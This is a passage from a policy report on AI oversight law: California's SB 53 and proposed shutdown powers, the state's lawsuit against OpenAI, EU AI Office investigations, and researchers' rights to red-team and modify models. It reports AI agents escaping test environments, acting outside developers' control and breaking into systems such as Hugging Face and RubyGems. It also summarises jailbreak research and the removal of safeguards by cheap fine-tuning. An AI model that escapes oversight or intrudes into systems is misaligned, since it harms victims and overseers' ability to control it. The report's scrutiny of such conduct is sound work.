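| Independent assessment | not compulsory | compulsory in training, development and deployment |
| Protected whistleblowers | certain employees | contractors and former employees as well |
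| Emergency shutdown | no specific state power | orders that take effect at once |

Verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests. They would have enough access to the models to assess them continuously, and would give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke an organisation's licence if it lacked independence or skill. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers no longer choose who assesses them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Assigning auditors would remove one source of that pressure. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers, but would also make audits more expensive.

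### How a shutdown order would work

A large developer would first have to show that it could shut down its models in an emergency, and independent organisations would test its procedures. State officials could then order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases where a company refuses to act.

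The developer would have to obey the order immediately. It could challenge the order in court, but the order would remain binding unless a judge temporarily suspended it. The usual alternative, requiring an agency to persuade a court first, could take too long if a model were already copying itself or attacking a power grid. But a mistaken order would disrupt customers and harm the company before anyone had tested the evidence.

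The recommendations include some protection against mistakes. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. OES would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. But if a company refused to disable a single capability, officials might have to choose between a much broader shutdown and doing nothing. They would also have little power over copies on independent servers.

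Officials would need someone to tell them quickly whether the evidence was compelling. OES currently receives summaries from the companies, which would be a poor basis for stopping a model used by millions of people. Without the stronger auditing proposals, the state could have the power to halt a model but very little information about when to do so. Under those proposals, a verification organisation that had followed the model through training could give regulators an assessment that did not come from the developer.

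The report also recommends letting the state limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, described this part of the report as a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The governor's office describes a power to set a cap, which is more flexible because a future official would decide how much automation to allow.

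Most of the early reactions Newsroom America published, including Bullock's praise for the report, came from a collection put out by the governor's office. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution to the debate without endorsing every proposal. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and job losses.

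None of it is binding until legislators act. They return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### An employee with an unreported test result

Suppose that in February 2027 a safety researcher at a large Californian developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Her colleagues already use the model to write code. She tells her manager, but the company sends nothing to the state.

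California's 15-day reporting deadline does not apply, because a dangerous ability is not a critical safety incident if nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also applies only to incidents. The company does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

The finding might appear in the next quarterly summary to OES. But the summary covers the risk from internal use, and the company could argue that a model available only to its own programmers is unlikely to contribute to a biological attack. The company would have a weaker defense if its published framework promised extra security for any model with this ability and it had added none. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, in the words of a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee,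 so the researcher would then have a violation to report.

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. She qualifies, but a programmer who happened to see the test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Under SB 53, she may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She does not have to prove either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises these two grounds.

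The company may not punish her for such a report or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it. It must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update her monthly on what it is doing about her concern. If it retaliates, she can sue and recover her legal fees.

These protections do not cover a conversation with a journalist or an outside evaluator. There is some reason to exclude journalists, who might publish details that help an attacker. Excluding evaluators is harder to defend, because a specialist from METR working in the same building could probably judge the test result faster than a lawyer in the attorney general's office. Employees may also want that protection after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

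Her report to the attorney general would be exempt from public-records requests. The exemption protects her identity and the details of the test, but the public might then learn about the model only if the state sued or the company disclosed it. SB 53 gives the attorney general no specific power to stop employees from using the model in the meantime.

Under the November recommendations, a verification organisation would test the model during development and could itself report the result to the state, so reporting would no longer depend on one employee's willingness to risk her career. Even so, a dangerous ability in a well-guarded model would probably not justify an emergency shutdown, because officials would need evidence that a catastrophe was imminent. From 2028, an auditor working under the Illinois law might also find the result, but with one audit a year, it could be many months old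 when the auditor found it.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These claims rest on laws older and broader than SB 53, which defines an incident narrowly, so Bonta can argue that OpenAI endangered the public even though nobody was hurt. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment even though it knew they were dangerous.

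The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

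California wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A court order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter more to a company of its size than a $1 million fine. But lawsuits are slow, and Bonta filed this one four months after the attack.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

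### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can replace or block state laws with federal law, which is called *pre-emption*. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another pre-emption clause proposed for the annual defence bill. They argued in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* that AI changes too quickly for states to give up the power to respond. Congress left the clause out of the final bill.

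The Trump administration then tried other ways to block state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already opened an inquiry suggesting that its own regulations might override such laws, and Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

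Developers reasonably complain about differing state laws, since they sell the same model nationwide and may have to report one incident under several deadlines. A single federal deadline would be simpler, but no federal statute yet exists to replace SB 53, and blocking it now would remove the quarterly reports on internal models and the protection for employees. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for labs to report incidents to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day, federal agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents, but it is voluntary.

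*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their residents. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework as a national minimum, which would let states add stricter rules. A federal maximum would bar stricter state rules and could rule out the November proposals.

The shutdown power would intensify this dispute. A company can comply with SB 53 by filing a report with California, and its customers in other states will notice no difference. But if California ordered Anthropic to halt a model, a bank in Ohio could lose its chatbot because of a decision by officials Ohioans didn't elect.

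## The European Commission's powers to inspect and restrict a model

The European Commission, the executive arm of the EU, can already restrict a model on the European market or have it withdrawn, whereas California's officials would need a new law before they could order a company to halt a model. The Commission's authority comes from the AI Act, passed in 2024, which *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the first comprehensive law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to the most powerful of these, known in the Act as models with *systemic risk*.

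Until August, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

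### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand information from a model's *provider*, the company that puts it on the market under its own name. This includes the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up and anything else the Commission needs to check whether they comply. Officials don't have to suspect a violation first. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

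Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. A provider that needs more time can ask for it before the deadline, but must give reasons.

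A company's answers to the Commission will often contain trade secrets, which officials must keep confidential under Article 78. The company therefore has less reason to withhold information from the Commission than from the public.

### Access to the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly if the information it has received is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

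Article 92 mentions access through APIs and to source code. The Commission set out much broader access in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may ask for the weights, for access to the servers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access the provider gives its employees. OpenAI's embedded evaluators receive only selected resources, so the rules let the Commission request more than those evaluators get.

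The provider must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. It would presumably have to switch off its classifiers if they blocked a test of hacking ability. The Commission can also make the provider disable any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise a dishonest provider could read the test questions and train its next model to pass.

The provider has some protection against excessive demands. The Commission must set out the tools, components, conditions and time limit in a decision, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A provider could argue that officials don't need its weights if they can answer their questions by querying the model.

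The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators all have agreements with the company. Such agreements raise doubts about the independence of some of the most experienced evaluators but don't automatically exclude them. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or the expert fails to protect secrets.

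### Restrictions and emergency measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties or, generally after an evaluation has raised serious concern, to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to take existing copies out of use.

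A provider can avoid the harsher measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the provider breaks these commitments or they prove ineffective, the Commission can reopen the case. A commitment to disable one dangerous capability would do much less damage to a bank whose chatbot runs on the model than a withdrawal would.

The procedural rules also let the Commission order *interim measures*, which could keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence of a violation. The rules set no minimum time for the provider to reply before an interim measure takes effect. A mistaken order could therefore do harm before the provider has answered the evidence, a weakness that California's proposal shares.

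### Fines and the right to reply

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider that fails to answer an information request, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to its model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can therefore fine a company for obstructing an investigation without proving that the model was dangerous.

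Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the provider can read most of the remaining file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the provider. This lets the provider defend itself without learning the secrets of others, such as a competitor that supplied evidence.

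The Commission can require anyone who claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose disputed material, they have a week to object. After a final decision, at least another week must pass before disclosure.

Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, but outsiders have fewer rights. A company that builds on a provider's model can file a complaint, and it may comment before the Commission closes a case that began with a complaint. The procedural rules give no such right to a hacking victim who doesn't build on the model.

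### Serious incidents and outside testing

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. They must report these incidents "without undue delay" and describe what they have done about them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before providers have to report it.

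The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, makes the duty more specific. It gives signatories roughly a couple of days to two weeks to make a first report, depending on the harm. New York's and California's deadlines span a similar range.

The Code also asks signatories to have independent outside experts test models with systemic risk. Signatories can generally skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are so few established evaluators, a company might rely on the second exception, and the Commission would then have to judge how hard it had searched.

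### A misleading answer about hacking

Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU. The AI Office asks for all its test results on whether the model can break into computer systems without human help. The provider sends results from tests with its classifiers on, in which the model refused almost every task. It leaves out an internal test in which the model, with the classifiers off, broke into most of the target systems.

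If the AI Office notices that every result came from the protected version, it can ask for the missing tests. If the reply is insufficient, the Office can open an evaluation, demand access to the model without classifiers and appoint experts to repeat the test. If the experts confirm the ability, the Commission could ask the provider to strengthen its safeguards, or restrict the model if that wasn't enough. The Commission could also fine the provider for the incomplete answer itself.

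The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover is above €500 million. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also impose a much smaller fine.

| Step | Time allowed by the rules | Assumed here |
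|---|---|---|
| First request | the Commission sets a deadline and may extend it | 18 days |
| Request for the missing tests | the same | 18 days |
| Access and testing | deadline for access set case by case; no fixed length for testing | 60 days |
| Reply to preliminary findings | at least 21 days | 21 days |

Even at this fairly quick assumed pace, the steps take 117 days, and officials would need more time to study the answers, draft the findings and decide on a fine. The model could stay on sale throughout unless the Commission ordered interim measures. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

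### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described them as the Commission's first use of its new powers, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

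The safety questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), testing by outside experts, and the monitoring of models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

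OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents by the end of July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems intrusion. The AI Office knew about the intrusion and was in touch with the company. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether the intrusion counts as a serious incident.

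Virkkunen later said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek reports that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

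In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. About 100 days after the first requests, the Commission had fined neither company. Bloomberg notes that the cases could raise tensions with the US government, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

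### Where the powers run out

The clearest gap is for models that a company keeps for itself. The legal definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model.

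Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. This is good evidence that OpenAI responded poorly to a known risk, but it doesn't settle whether the duty applied to an unreleased model, which a court may have to decide. Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future incidents may not be.

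Anthropic's Model 2 would be another test of the exemption. Anthropic has no plans to release it, but its staff use it heavily every day, which is hard to describe as prototyping.

The Commission also has little power over companies that don't offer their models in Europe. Its 2025 draft guidelines broadly defined placing a model on the market, including free downloads and access through an API or cloud service, according to Mondaq's *Clarifying Obligations Under The AI Act* (2025). A company that heavily modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. But a developer that supplied no one in the EU could still run an agent that broke into a German website. The Commission would have no European sales to stop, and the victim would have to rely on other laws.

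The Commission can order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, but cannot effectively recall copies that people have already downloaded. Most people running private copies would not be providers under the Act. Officials would have to identify a dangerous ability before the developer published the weights, when the model might still fall under the research exemption.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is about four for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, and testing models would add to their work. The Scientific Panel can help, and it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission also told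 reporters in September that it was building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models. Until those are ready, it may have no safe place to run a model's weights, even if it has the legal right to demand them.

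## Rights of outsiders to test, repair and change a model

The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand access to a model. A university researcher, or a bank that rents a chatbot, usually has no such law to rely on, so what they may do depends mostly on the provider's terms and on who holds the weights.

The rights to test a model, publish its flaws and alter it are separate. A researcher may be free to test a model and publish the results but still have no way to fix what they found. A *modification right* is a legal or contractual right to alter, repair or retrain a system, held by someone other than the party that controls it.

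| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test | possible with an account, which the provider can close | possible in private, on the tester's own hardware |
| Publish a flaw | possible, but at the risk of losing the account or being sued | possible without that risk to access, though existing copies stay unrepaired |
| Alter | limited to the customer's own application and any retraining the provider offers | possible for anyone with a copy, within the licence |

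### How terms of service deter testers

Anyone who wants to test a hosted model must first open an account and accept the terms of service, which include a usage policy listing what users may not ask for. If a user breaks the policy, the company can close the account or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws.

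A safety test often looks like misuse. To find out whether a chatbot will write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware. *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreaks by Shen and colleagues, took its 13 "forbidden scenarios" from OpenAI's usage policy, including fraud, hate speech and malware.

Companies have closed researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues cite the example of their co-author Reid Southen, a film artist who investigated with the scientist Gary Marcus whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted material. Losing an account can harm more than one project, because the researcher may also need it for other work.

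Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects. Some researchers choose milder subjects, for example testing text when images would reveal more. Others share a finding only with close contacts because they don't know whether they may publish the result, the method or the prompts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

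Several companies run programmes that give some researchers better access to their models. But the company chooses who gets in, and it could favour researchers who share its views. Applicants without connections at the company may never receive an answer.

### The safe harbour proposal

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed its policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research.

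Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures, because protection from one still leaves them exposed to the other. For example, an automated filter can close a researcher's account even if the company has promised not to sue.

For the technical part, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option protects researchers before they start, but it could exclude someone like Southen, who had no university backing. The second is open to anyone, but leaves researchers without access while they wait.

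"Good faith" needs a definition, or criminals would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues start from the definition the US Department of Justice adopted in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith computer security researchers. The work must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harm, and the results must serve mainly to improve security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend this definition to cover research on other unwanted behaviour, such as biased answers. The department's policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

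The companies' best objection is that they cannot know a user's intentions. Someone collecting instructions for an attack may send the same prompts as a researcher, and a company that has promised to leave accounts open could respond more slowly. Rules about conduct can partly address this, for example by requiring researchers to register an account or limit how much harmful output they collect. Such rules don't help much when a single answer would be dangerous, and a company could reasonably insist on supervised testing in those cases.

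HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it builds on HackerOne's 2022 safe harbour for traditional software and gives organisations a common standard for authorising and protecting AI research. It puts the 2024 idea into a form that companies can adopt, but it protects researchers only when the company concerned has adopted it.

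### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

A safe harbour protects researchers but does not ensure that anyone acts on their reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The specialists want developers to adopt a new standard for protecting researchers, reporting flaws and coordinating the response. In a talk on the same plan, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) adds financial incentives for people who find flaws. He argues that the systems have too many possible flaws and too many kinds of user for the companies' own teams to cover.

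Coordination matters because different models often share a weakness. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that text designed to defeat one model's safeguards could also work on others. If a researcher reports such a jailbreak to only one company, other companies' models remain exposed, but publishing it would also inform attackers. With shared infrastructure, the researcher could send one report to every affected developer, much as coordinated disclosure works for a software component used in many programs.

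The system for reporting software bugs fits AI flaws imperfectly. A maintainer can usually reproduce a software bug and patch it, but a model may give a biased answer in only some attempts, and its developer may dispute that the answer is a flaw. A useful report would therefore have to record the model's version, the prompts, the number of attempts and how often the problem appeared. Even a good report does not give its author the power to make the developer fix the problem.

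### The request to the US Copyright Office

Researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

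In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which advocates for security researchers, asked the Copyright Office to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which also covers discriminatory, sexual or infringing output. A group of academics, including Longpre, supported them. Good-faith security research was already exempt, but it was unclear whether that exemption covered someone who made a chatbot discriminate by race without exposing a security weakness.

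The supporters named three barriers: accounts that a company can revoke, limits on how many requests a user can send, and safeguards that block prompts or answers. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

Opponents included an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of copyright owners. They said the exemption could apply to almost any device containing AI, including disc players, and that the supporters had not identified the technical locks they needed to break. A representative of the copyright owners also argued that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

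Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the research was important and narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies offer as online services. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the researchers' use was probably lawful under copyright, and all four fair use factors would favour them if anyone did have a claim. Perlmutter still recommended refusing the exemption.

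One reason the Librarian refused the exemption was that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own services, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have limited that control, so OpenAI could still have closed a researcher's account for breaking its terms.

Her other reason was that the research probably didn't involve an act that Section 1201 prohibits. A researcher who rewords a prompt to get past a filter gets a different answer, but may not have gained access to any copyrighted work. The Office noted that it was unsettled whether a model can be copyrighted, and that users of a hosted service may never reach the model itself, because other programs relay the messages.

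The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, as saying the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Perlmutter had suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act.

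### What the refusal changed

Supporters of the exemption lost, but they welcomed the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls it "good news" because the Office indicated that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A researcher threatened under the DMCA can now cite that analysis. But the Register wrote that a violation was unlikely on the evidence before her, and a court could judge another technique differently.

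The reasoning also explains why the law treats hosted and open-weight models so differently in practice. The Office found no evidence that Section 1201 had held back research on open models such as Meta's Llama 2. It quoted Longpre and colleagues, who observed that researchers concentrate on Meta's models because they can test a downloaded copy without risking an account. This skews research toward open models, and the hosted models with the most users may get less independent scrutiny as a result.

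Someone who wanted to examine the AI model in a television or a car might have to break a technical lock, the kind of act Section 1201 was written to address. Supporters of an exemption gave the Copyright Office no examples of such research, so its 2024 analysis largely leaves open how the law applies to these devices.

In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office said on 28 October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The one left out, for medical device repair, drew enough opposition that its supporters must argue for it again. *Policy Pulse* (2026) had pointed out that the exemption for good-faith security research was temporary. That exemption is among those the Office means to renew, so it looks likely to last until October 2030.

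The Office has sorted the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The deadline for new petitions was 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed it must wait three years or persuade Congress. To do better than in 2024, an AI researcher would need to identify a specific lock, show that bypassing it might break Section 1201, and show that the company's terms would not stop the research anyway.

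### Anthropic's reporting programme and the federal clearinghouse

For a hosted model, an outsider's most practical option is often a channel the developer has set up. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It resembles a *bug bounty*, in which a company pays people who report flaws, though Anthropic did not mention payment in its announcement. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

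Researchers now know where to report a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic has reason to want their reports before an attacker finds the same method. But Anthropic reviews each submission itself, using a proposed severity scale it is developing with other companies. The programme does not cover reports that Fable 5 gives biased advice about loans. Anthropic also does not say in the announcement when a researcher may publish a finding that it has rejected or failed to fix.

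Some reports will reach the government as well as the company. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It also promised to join an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 established. The clearinghouse could help agencies notice when several reports describe the same weakness.

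These promises let the government check whether Anthropic's repairs work more thoroughly than any individual researcher can. They don't give the person who found the flaw a right to hear the outcome, and Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to pass on.

### What a holder of open weights can change

A person or company that downloads a model's weights controls that copy. They can fine-tune it, edit the weights directly, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or combine it with another model. They can also replace the system prompt and add or remove filters around the model.

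In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original model avoided questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China or gave official answers to them. To correct this, Perplexity had people identify about 300 such subjects and trained the model further on around 40,000 prompts. It could do so because DeepSeek had released the model's weights. A customer with access only to DeepSeek's hosted service could have done no more than complain to the company.

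Outsiders face limits in repairing a model even when they have its weights. Developers of open-weight models often do not release the training data, so an outsider may be able to correct a bad answer without finding out what caused it. Fine-tuning a model to fix one flaw can also cause another. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A company that repairs a model therefore has to test it again, and many lack the developer's test suite.

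### What licences permit

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, including commercially, if they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Meta's licences for its Llama models were more restrictive. They allowed modification but prohibited a list of harmful uses, and they required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out to get Meta's permission. The size limit would rarely have affected a researcher testing or repairing a model. The list of prohibited uses could matter more, because a test for harmful behaviour may resemble a use the licence forbids.

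A developer can sue someone who breaks its licence, if it can find them and a court accepts that the licence is enforceable. The threat of a lawsuit may deter an established company from selling a version with no safeguards, but it will not stop an anonymous user.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

A company that changes a general-purpose model enough becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act, with duties of its own. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, which a company crosses if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

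Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, which puts the one-third threshold at 2 × 10²⁴. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own customer-service records might use 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.05% of the original amount, far below the threshold. A company that continued the training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed it and become a provider, but its duties would generally be limited to the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

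Many developers do not publish how much computing power they used to train a model. If the modifier can neither know nor estimate the figure, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²³ operations, the threshold at which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, they use a third of 10²⁵. The model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so its modifier would then become a provider at about 3.3 × 10²² operations. That is one-sixtieth of the limit that would apply if the developer had disclosed the figure, so an outsider can take on extra legal duties because the developer did not disclose it.

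Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A modification that small would fall far below the EU's threshold. Small businesses that adapt a model for ordinary work therefore avoid becoming providers under the rule, but so does someone who strips out the safeguards with a few minutes of training. Other laws may apply to what that person does next.

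### A hosted customer with a flaw to fix

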